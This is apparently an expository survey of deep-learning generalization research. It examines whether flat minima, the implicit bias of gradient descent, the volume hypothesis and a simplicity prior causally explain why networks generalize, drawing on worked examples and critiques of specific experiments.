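In the two-weight network, suppose $a=2$ and $b=0.6$. The gradient is $(0.12, 0.4)$. With $\rho=0.1$, the uphill point is about $(2.03, 0.70)$, where the gradient is $(0.29, 0.83)$. The flattest perfect solution has $a=b$, so $a^2-b^2$ shows how far the weights are from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step lowers this difference from 3.64 by 0.0015, and a SAM step lowers it by 0.02. Repeated steps will therefore tend to take SAM to a flatter solution.

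SAM has improved accuracy on many image tasks, but this doesn't show that flatness caused the gains. SAM changes every step of training, so it is a fat-handed intervention, and several studies suggest that the gains come at least partly from effects other than flatness. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM can lower the largest curvature without improving generalization. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, in a simple linear model, SAM favours solutions with a small sum of absolute weights, which is a different property from flatness. In a 2023 study of modern architectures, Andriushchenko and others found that sharpness correlated weakly with generalization, and in some cases sharper networks did better. Wen and colleagues proved that flatness guarantees generalization for some models, but that for others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data.

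Raising the learning rate is another way to get flatter minima. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. In the two-weight network, it can settle at $a=b=1$ with any learning rate below 1, but at $a=10$, $b=0.1$ the learning rate must be below about 0.02.

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, used this limit to see what else changes along with sharpness. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent over a wide range of learning rates, starting from the same weights and stopping at the same loss. Below a critical rate, the sharpness and norm of the final weights hardly depended on the learning rate. Above it, sharpness fell and the norm rose. Test error was often lowest at an intermediate rate, where neither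 sharpness nor the norm was at its minimum. So the learning rate is fat-handed too, and we can't tell from these results how much of the change in test error came from sharpness.

### Pushing networks towards sharp minima

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) instead made minima sharper in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They used grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but reaches high test accuracy much later, often after tens of thousands more steps. The delay lets researchers see which properties change when generalization begins.

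In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13 because counting restarts at 97. Its sharpness, as measured by relative flatness, changed little while the network was memorizing, then dropped at about the time test accuracy rose. Neural collapse, another candidate explanation for generalization, began earlier. In neural collapse, the network's last internal representations of all the inputs in a class shrink towards a single point.

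Han and colleagues then intervened on both neural collapse and flatness. When they added a loss term that worked against neural collapse, the collapse disappeared and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed the same, which is good evidence that networks can generalize without it. When they added a term that rewarded sharpness instead, accuracy fell.

| Task and network | Validation accuracy, normal training | Validation accuracy, sharpness rewarded throughout |
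|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-10 | About 78% | About 60% |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | About 43% | About 38% |

In separate runs they removed the reward at epoch 200 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 150 on ImageNet-100, and accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10 the sharpness value fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, though elsewhere in the paper they call it "potentially necessary".

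The results don't show that generalization requires flatness. A network that classifies 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly is doing six times as well as guessing, and 38% on a hundred classes is 38 times the guessing rate. At most, the experiment shows that the best accuracy requires flatness. The recovery is also harder to interpret because Han and colleagues applied standard regularization after removing the reward, so two things changed.

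A larger problem is what the reward does to the network. To save computation, Han and colleagues used an upper limit on relative flatness instead of the exact value. For one training image it is

$$\|W\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \, \left(1 - p_1^2 - p_2^2 - \dots - p_K^2\right)$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer, $\phi$ is the input to that layer, and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the probabilities the network gives to the $K$ classes. With ten classes, the bracket is about 0.02 when the network gives the right class 99% and 0.9 when it gives every class 10%. Training can therefore collect the reward by making the network unsure about images it has seen. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the term conflicts with the usual loss, which falls as the network becomes surer of the right answer. Less certainty on training images could lower accuracy on new ones whether or not flatness matters,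 so the intervention may fail Woodward's condition that it affect the outcome only through the intended variable.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found another defect. Adding the same vector to each class's row of $W$ adds the same number to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores. The exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the upper limit can grow without bound. Opazo gave one training step with the sharpness reward to pairs of networks with identical outputs, one of them shifted until its upper limit was a hundred times larger. The outputs then differed in all 45 pairs. He deliberately exaggerated the shift, and in ordinarily trained networks the effect on the upper limit was only about 10% to 12% at first. Still, a reward that can change two networks differently when they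 compute the same function cannot be an intervention on flatness alone.

Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs partly confirmed the original result. With the reward, accuracy was on average 10.6 points lower than in matched runs, and it rose by 11.9 points after he removed the reward and made the scheduled changes to the optimizer. But no run clearly reproduced grokking. Three of the five runs memorized the training set without a large enough gap in test accuracy, and two had the gap without memorizing. He concludes that it is still unclear whether generalization requires exact relative flatness.

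Han and colleagues also report that encouraging flatter minima barely improves generalization. They attribute this to SGD already finding flat minima, which leaves little to gain. Jiang and colleagues warned about this problem in 2019, since nobody can switch off an optimizer's built-in bias to get a clean comparison. But if rewarding sharpness harms generalization through uncertainty, the same asymmetry would appear even if flatness had no effect. The two explanations predict different results when flatness-seeking training starts from a network that has only memorized its training data.

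### Flat minima that memorize

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) ran that experiment. Harwani trained small transformers with one or two layers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the number pairs for training and the rest for validation. The four training conditions were no regularization, weight decay, SAM, and SAM with weight decay. Harwani repeated each with five random seeds and tried nine values of the SAM radius $\rho$. A run counted as generalizing once training and validation accuracy both passed 99%.

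None of the 20 runs without regularization or the 180 with SAM alone reached that mark, but 198 of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, did. The table gives averages for the one-layer network and addition modulo 97. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss, and the last column is a rough estimate from the ratio of two of Harwani's sharpness measures.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Epoch of generalization | Final validation accuracy | Sharpness | Squared norm of weights |
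|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | – | 25.9% | 0.0017 | 4,300 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9% | 0.157 | 2,200 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.75$ | 0 of 5 | – | 36.1% | 0.000036 | 4,200 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.75$, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 3,290 | 99.8% | 0.92 | 970 |

SAM alone made the minimum thousands of times flatter than weight decay did, but the network still memorized the training data. The SAM minimum is also flatter by Han and colleagues' own measure. So flatness is not sufficient for generalization on this task. This may be partly because a network that gives its training answers probabilities close to 1 has very little curvature, whether it learned addition or memorized each sum.

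This does not yet answer Han and colleagues, who claimed that flatness is necessary but warned that it isn't sufficient without representative features. The evidence against necessity comes from networks that generalized at sharp minima. Among two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 97, the unregularized ones had an average sharpness of 4.1 and a validation accuracy of 34.5%, while those trained with weight decay and SAM at $\rho=0.5$ had an average sharpness of 5.3 and an accuracy of 99.9%. Relative flatness was also similar in the two groups. Sharpness varied a lot between seeds, so the match is only rough. Still, networks that reached similar values by different routes had very different accuracies, which shouldn't happen if flatness worked like the temperature of a gas, whose effects don't depend on how the gas reached it.

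Both papers can be right about what they observed. Han and colleagues followed networks through training and saw sharpness drop as generalization began. Harwani compared networks trained in different ways and found that the ones that generalized were usually sharper.

SAM made networks generalize earlier when weight decay was present. For the one-layer network, it reduced the number of epochs needed by a factor of up to 3.99 on addition modulo 97, at $\rho=1$, and up to 3.4 on modulo 113. For the two-layer networks, the largest reductions were by factors of about 2.0 and 1.6. Since each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, halving the number of epochs saves roughly no computation.

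### Selecting a solution and reaching it sooner

Harwani supports the experiments with a theorem about a two-layer network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One set of weights memorizes the training set, using a separate hidden unit for each of the $n$ training examples, and outputs zero for everything else. Another generalizes, using a hidden unit for each pattern of the first $C$ numbers, where $C$ is at least 2. Both fit the training set perfectly, and a number $r$ sets the scale of the weights.

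For each training example, exactly one hidden unit is active in either network, and its contribution to the Hessian trace is the same. Both networks therefore have trace

$$r^2 + \frac{d+1}{r^2}$$

With $d=20$, $C=2$, $r=1$ and $n=100$, the memorizing and generalizing networks both have a trace of 22, but the squared norm of the weights is 38,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one. The memorizing network needs a hundred units with large weights, while four units with small weights are enough to compute the rule. Here a preference for small weights would favour the generalizing network, but a preference for a small trace would not distinguish the two.

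The last part of the theorem concerns stability, meaning whether training stays at a minimum or moves away. The memorizing network's largest curvature is $22/100 = 0.22$. With a learning rate of 5, gradient descent can settle wherever the largest curvature is below 0.4, so it would stay at this minimum. In the approximation Harwani uses, SAM behaves as if a curvature $h$ were $h(1+\gamma h)$, where $\gamma$ increases with the radius. If $\gamma=10$, 0.22 becomes 0.70, which is above 0.4, so SAM leaves the minimum. Harwani thinks this is why SAM speeds up generalization once weight decay has made the weights small.

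But the theorem gives only a condition for leaving the memorizing network, not for reaching the generalizing one. In the same example, at least 25 of the 100 training inputs share one pattern in their first two numbers, and they all affect the same hidden unit. This gives the generalizing network a largest curvature of at least 1, so gradient descent and SAM would both move away from it at the settings that make SAM leave the memorizing network. More generally, when the two networks have the same scale and fit the same examples, the generalizing network's largest curvature is always at least as large as the memorizing network's, because the memorizing network spreads its curvature as evenly as possible. The theorem shows that two networks can have the same trace and generalize differently, but it doesn't explain why SAM with weight decay reaches the generalizing network sooner.

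In Harwani's runs, weight decay explains why a network learned addition rather than remaining a lookup table, and SAM helps explain why it had learned addition by epoch 5,000 rather than epoch 11,000. Woodward's account treats both as causes, but SAM's effect depends on weight decay. Without weight decay, SAM does not make these networks generalize.

It is also unclear whether SAM speeds up generalization by making minima flatter. One-layer networks trained with both SAM and weight decay ended sharper on average than those trained with weight decay alone at 17 of the 18 combinations of radius and task. They also tended to have smaller weights, as the table shows for one radius. SAM may have helped weight decay shrink the weights faster, in which case flatness could be a side effect or play no part. One test would be to adjust weight decay so that the weight norm follows the same path with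 and without SAM, then compare when generalization begins.

Harwani's evidence that flatness is insufficient comes only from modular addition, with full-batch training and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. He also ran SAM with weight decay on CIFAR-10, MNIST and two language tasks, and again found faster generalization up to some radius. But those networks generalize under ordinary training, and he says he couldn't isolate the cause. His CIFAR-10 results therefore don't rule out that flatness contributes to accuracy there, as Han and colleagues believe.

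Weight decay changes other things besides the norm, so its success doesn't establish that a small norm selects the generalizing solution. Harwani limits the claim to networks trained with AdamW and SAM, because another team found that a different optimizer reached generalizing solutions at much larger norms. One proposal is that weight decay favours whichever internal computation gives the same outputs with smaller weights, and testing that requires examining the network's internal computations.

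## Testing whether gradient descent is needed

Weight decay is easy to leave out of training, but removing the implicit bias of gradient descent is harder because it means fitting the network in some other way. Theorists have identified this bias in simple models. For deep networks, researchers have replaced gradient descent with random guessing and compared the results.

### What gradient descent prefers

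Consider a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with input $x = (1,2)$ and target $y = 5$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits the example exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(y - w\cdot x)\,x$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1,2). With a learning rate of 0.1, weights that start at (0,0) go to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1,2). That solution has a norm of about 2.2, the smallest of any pair that fits.

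If the weights start at (3, −1), the model predicts 1, which is 4 too low. Adding (1, 2) to the weights raises the prediction by 5, so gradient descent adds 0.8 times (1, 2) and ends at (3.8, 0.6), with a norm of about 3.8. The weights (1, 2) and (3.8, 0.6) both fit the training example, but for a new input of (2, 1) they predict 4 and 8.2, respectively.

Changing only the starting weights is an intervention on initialization that easily meets Woodward's conditions. The result means that "gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm" leaves out a cause, the initialization. Gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting point, because it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training input.

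In classification, the usual loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a straight line can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the separating line with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the starting weights.

Small norms describe the bias less well in deeper models. A linear network with several layers multiplies its weight matrices together, and its predictions depend only on the product. Suppose the training data fix three entries of a product with two rows and two columns, and leave the top-left entry $w$ free:

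$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The usual norms are all smallest at $w = 0$, but Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed in 2020 that gradient descent can push $w$ towards infinity. In their setting, the determinant of the product keeps its sign throughout training. If it starts positive, $w$ times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. As the bottom-right entry shrinks towards 0, $w$ has to grow without limit. The result is close to a matrix of rank one, in which each row is a multiple of the other. With $w = 100$, for example, changing the 0 to 0.01 would make the rank exactly one. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several other proofs that gradient descent on linear networks favours low rank.

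Most proofs of this sort cover one kind of network, and many assume that training converges. Both limitations motivated the more general analysis in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), which still covers only linear networks.

Knowing where gradient descent ends up also doesn't tell us whether another method would do worse. Suppose we draw the two starting weights independently from a standard normal distribution. Gradient descent corrects the part of the weights along (1,2) and leaves the perpendicular part random. Now suppose we skip gradient descent, draw weights repeatedly from the same distribution, and keep only those that fit the example almost exactly. The part along (1,2) must again be correct, and the perpendicular part is random with the same distribution as before. Both methods therefore produce the same distribution of solutions, so in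 this model, using gradient descent instead of guessing makes no difference to generalization.

### Guessing the weights

The volume hypothesis implies that something similar is true of deep networks, because if solutions that generalize are plentiful, nearly any search should end at one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method they called Guess and Check. It draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it classifies all the training images correctly, and otherwise draws again.

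Huang and colleagues had already found some indirect evidence in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient ones, and every version generalized far better than a linear model. But all 13 methods might share a bias because they improve the weights step by step, which Guess and Check does not do.

Guessing can take a huge number of attempts. Someone who labelled images by flipping coins would get 32 two-class labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They showed that it could classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so solutions that generalized badly did exist. The guessed networks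 nevertheless beat linear models and had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD.

Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar normalized losses. They normalized by dividing by the size of the weights because, once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any classification. In their slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" if networks weren't grouped by loss, since most guessed networks had higher losses.

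They also trained on more images and classes using methods that try small changes to the weights and keep improvements. Accuracy was similar to that of SGD, but they noted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such methods don't sample weight space evenly.

In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues trained many networks with SGD and counted how often training arrived at each function. They then estimated how often randomly drawn networks that fit the same data would compute each function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, which suggests that SGD behaves roughly like a random sampler. However, they estimated the second probability with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

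Jonas Geiping and colleagues kept gradient descent but removed the randomness by computing each step from the whole training set. With explicit regularization added, this method generalized as well as SGD on CIFAR-10. The noise in SGD is therefore not necessary for good generalization, but the experiment doesn't show how well gradient descent generalizes without noise or added regularization, or whether the direction of the gradient matters.

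### Correcting the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in how Chiang's team trained with SGD. The team drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs large. Once the network fitted the training images, its loss and gradients were tiny, so SGD practically stopped.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights, using 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With starting weights scaled in the standard way, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score. They also trained some of the guessed networks further with SGD, although these already fitted the data, and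 test accuracy rose in almost every case.

Next they varied the width of the network. Using LeNet, a multilayer perceptron and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared 100 networks from each method that fit the training images, at each training set size. Wider networks did better when SGD trained them, but guessed networks did about equally well at almost every width. The chance that a random draw fit the training images also stayed the same. So the benefit of width in these experiments came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks.

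Adding layers, by contrast, made guessed networks worse, while networks trained with SGD got worse or stayed the same. Random draws also fitted the training images less often in deeper networks. Because both methods showed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better when there is enough data. We also can't use these two results to divide the credit between SGD and the architecture in fixed shares, because the effect of either can depend on the other.

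Chiang's team concluded that guessed networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein traced this result to the way the team normalized the loss, which doesn't make losses comparable between networks of different widths. With a normalization based on how sharply the outputs respond to the input, the same kind of comparison gives the opposite result. Average accuracy over all guessed networks is the better measure because it doesn't depend on either normalization.

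### Two theorems about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs. The learner must recover an unknown low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the matrix has 25 entries and the learner sees 15 sums, so infinitely many matrices fit. The learner writes its answer as a product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width. New data are weighted sums that the training sums cannot determine.

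Their first theorem covers functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output changes sign when the input does. As the width grows, guessing does no better on new sums than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the training data, because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting 15 sums then leaves the other ten directions random, just as fitting one example left the perpendicular direction random in the two-weight model. Earlier work proved that gradient descent recovers the matrix in two-layer networks with no nonlinear function, given suitable training sums and very small starting weights. In such cases, guessing is provably worse than gradient descent.

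The second theorem concerns depth. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, guessed products that fit the training sums are increasingly likely to be close to it as the depth grows. The chance of a poor answer falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In this case the volume hypothesis is true, and gradient descent is unnecessary.

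The theorems assume different distributions of weights, because the second rescales the product to a fixed size. The second also requires the unknown matrix to have rank one, as deep random products tend to. Random guessing might work less well for a matrix of higher rank. In this model, random guessing works when the typical random product resembles the unknown matrix, so the data matter as much as the architecture.

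Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result for ordinary networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. Suppose a small network with width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the correct answers to within a small tolerance. Draw a larger network with width $W$ and depth $D$ uniformly from all those that fit $n$ training examples, with every weight inside a fixed range. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network is off by more than the tolerance is at most about

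$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof counts the ways of placing the small network inside the large one. Many weights of the large network can then vary without much effect on its output, so solutions that agree with the small network take up a lot of room. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights from a finite list of values and labels without errors. This one allows continuous weights, and a version of it still gives a guarantee when some of the training labels are wrong.

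Suppose the small network has width 5 and depth 3, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10. The large network has roughly ten million weights, but the formula gives $150{,}000/n$, so a guarantee may need far fewer examples than there are weights. It would still be vacuous for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the constants, which grow with the number of inputs and outputs, loosen it further.

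The limit grows with $W$, so it becomes useless if the network gets wider while the training set stays the same. This is consistent with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, in which guessing fails at large width with a fixed number of training sums. Neither result rules out that guessing works when the data grow with the network.

### How much room a trained network takes up

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely randomly drawn weights are to behave almost the same as a trained network. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the network's predictions had changed by more than a small threshold. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same, then calculated the probability of drawing initial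 weights from that region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, far too low to find such a network by guessing.

The volume hypothesis compares the volumes of good and bad solutions, so such a small number doesn't count against it. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of a 3.4-million-weight image network on CIFAR-10. They trained one version to do badly on a held-out set of images while still fitting the training data, so it generalized worse. At the end of training, this poisoned network occupied a smaller region than the normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. Its region had been larger until around step 30,000, when it began to overfit.

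The result is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the poisoned network is an unusually bad solution that training had to be pushed towards. A typical interpolating solution would be a more informative comparison. The size of a single region can also mislead, because the volume hypothesis could be true even if each good region were small, provided there were many, as Fan and colleagues point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025).

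The estimates may be far off. Random directions usually miss the few in which a network tolerates large changes, so a simple estimate comes out much too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. They also doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training picks weights in exact proportion to how probable they were at the start and how well they fit the data, and prefer a weaker version, in which training may be biased within a region but chooses between regions according to their size.

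### Larger training sets

Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the relevant volumes directly. In many of their tasks, most weight settings that fitted the data generalized about as well as, or better than, networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's and suspected that this explained the disagreement.

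To check, they trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes. Each weight could only be 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite, though far too large to count. The smallest network had 75,958 weights.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. The program walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, typically between three and nine, and measures training and test accuracy after each change. It keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of the two accuracies. Writing $g$ for this estimate, it accepts a move with probability

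$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(\text{current combination})}{g(\text{proposed combination})}\right)$$

and raises the estimate for wherever it ends up. Common combinations therefore become harder to enter, and the program has to visit rare ones too. When it has visited all of them about equally often, it starts making smaller corrections. The longest run took 645 hours. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the most common test accuracy is what someone should expect from random guessing.

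The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy in percent. The guessing column shows the most common accuracy, and the other columns show average accuracies for networks trained with gradients.

| Dataset | Training images | Random guessing | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
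| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient-based learning did better in every comparison, including those with a deeper and a wider network, but its lead was much smaller with 600 images than with 30. Full-batch gradient descent led by 30.2 points on 30 MNIST images and by 13.5 points on 600. The smallest lead in any comparison at 600 images was 5.4 points. The trend between 300 and 600 images is less clear, because the lead widened in four of the twelve comparisons. Only one of those increases was larger than about a point, though, and accuracy often varied by several points between training runs.

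Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on how one measures it. With 30 MNIST training images, the guessed network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The MNIST result is therefore poor evidence that guessing would catch up if the training set kept growing, though the Fashion-MNIST result is somewhat better.

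Pakman and colleagues also found that wider guessed networks usually did a little better, by at most 2.4 points. This contradicts Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets. Their reconciliation of the earlier studies is plausible, but those studies differ in more than the number of training images. Yang and colleagues, for example, also found a network that lost the advantage once it was wide enough.

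### What else changes when gradient descent is removed

Replacing gradient descent with guessing is a clean intervention on the search method, because the researcher chooses the method and keeps the images and architecture the same. It is a less clean intervention on the implicit bias of gradient descent, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

One difference is that Guess and Check keeps the first network that fits, while Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 passes through the data, which usually continues training well after the network fits. The extra training can widen the margin and improve accuracy. Comparing networks with equal losses doesn't solve this problem, because if gradient descent generalizes better partly by reaching lower losses, holding the loss fixed removes that part of its effect. The comparison then tests only whether gradient descent helps in some way other than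 by lowering the loss.

The scale of the starting weights is another difference. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing it moved SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points but did not affect guessing. In the matrix experiments of Alexander and colleagues, gradient descent began with small weights, while guessing drew weights of ordinary size. Some of gradient descent's advantage there may depend on the small start, as the two-weight example suggests. The evidence therefore supports crediting the advantage over guessing to gradient descent combined with a suitable start.

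Random guessing also requires choosing a distribution to draw the weights from, and a different distribution could make other solutions common. Anyone who claims that most interpolating solutions generalize has to specify how the weights are drawn, just as anyone who makes a claim about lowering total cholesterol has to specify how it is lowered.

If guessing and gradient descent did equally well, gradient descent would not be needed in that case. It could still have a bias, because its bias and the architecture's could each be enough alone, just as one gene can back up another.

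These experiments are also far from the networks that prompted the puzzle. CIFAR-10 has 83 times as many training images as the largest set Pakman and colleagues used, and none of their experiments used it. With binary weights, every network of a given size has the same norm, so a preference for small norms cannot favour one over another. Their gradient method keeps real-valued weights but uses only the signs of those weights to make predictions, which may give it a different bias from standard gradient descent. They accept that their networks differ from typical ones, and say they wanted to isolate effects that are otherwise hard to observe.

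Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data as well as the training set, so saying that solutions that generalize occupy more volume does not explain why they do. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation. They think the larger volume follows from a bias toward simple functions built into the architecture. Testing that idea requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on test error.

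## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization

The idea that networks generalize because their architectures favor simple functions combines two claims, that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones and that simple functions do better on new data. Experiments with small networks give good evidence for the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on the data, and philosophers dispute whether a function's simplicity is any reason to expect it to generalize.

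### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same one, so some functions will come up more often than others if we draw the weights at random. The probability $P(f)$ of drawing the function $f$ is the network's prior over functions. It depends on the architecture and on how we draw the weights, but not on training data.

Even a single unit has a very uneven prior over functions. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. We draw both weights from a bell curve centred on zero.

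| Weights | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_1$ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_2$ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_2$ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 |

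There are 16 functions of two binary inputs, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of 1/16. Here the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/4, and ten functions never occur. The number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that all possible counts are equally likely for any number of inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 input patterns and the count ranges from 0 to 127, so the always-0 function has a probability of 1/128. About $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ functions output 1 for exactly 64 patterns, and their combined probability is also 1/128.

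A deep network can compute every function of seven binary inputs, and there are $2^{128}$ of them, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis sampled random weights for such networks in 2018 to see which functions came up. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs in order from input 0000000 to input 1111111. To measure complexity they used a Lempel-Ziv method, which belongs to the same family as the methods that compress zip files. It cuts the string into pieces and starts a new piece whenever the next stretch has not appeared before. The string 0101… needs only three pieces, while an irregular string needs many. If $K(f)$ is the resulting complexity, the probabilities stayed under a ceiling:

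$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for every function. With $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling.

A theorem about computers suggests why this might happen. If we type a program by flipping coins, a particular 10-bit program turns up about once in 1,024 tries, and a particular 100-bit program almost never does. Outputs that a short program can produce are therefore common. The theorem applies to general-purpose computers and to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an output, which no algorithm can calculate. In neural networks, researchers have observed the ceiling using a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

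### Changing the strength of the preference

A network could have this bias and generalize for some other reason, so a causal test has to vary the bias itself. That is hard in networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, because the scale of the weights barely changes the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used hyperbolic tangent units instead in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 study. With small starting weights, such a network is in an ordered regime, where different inputs get similar outputs. Large starting weights put it in a chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. In the extreme chaotic limit, with infinitely wide and deep networks, every function is equally likely.

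The team used networks with ten layers of 40 units and drew the starting weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. They chose a target function, trained each network on 64 of the 128 input patterns until it made no training errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts.

On simple targets, networks with a standard deviation of 8 made many more test errors than networks with a standard deviation of 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing uniformly among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. The network with the stronger bias usually found a function simpler than the target, and the network with the weaker bias usually found a more complex one.

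Both networks favour simple functions. Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability falls only as $2^{-K/2}$, a function of complexity 20 is about a trillion times as likely as a function of complexity 100. But there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions of complexity 100, so a random draw is still about a trillion times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20. The two effects nearly cancel in the network with a standard deviation of 1, while the network with a standard deviation of 8 mostly produces complex functions.

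Both networks favour simple functions, so that preference fails Lipton's difference condition as an explanation of why one did better. They differ in how strongly they favour them. Mingard and colleagues also tested this by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. When they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the error of the uniform method rose steadily, while that of the strongly biased network hardly changed because its bias already steered it away from complex functions.

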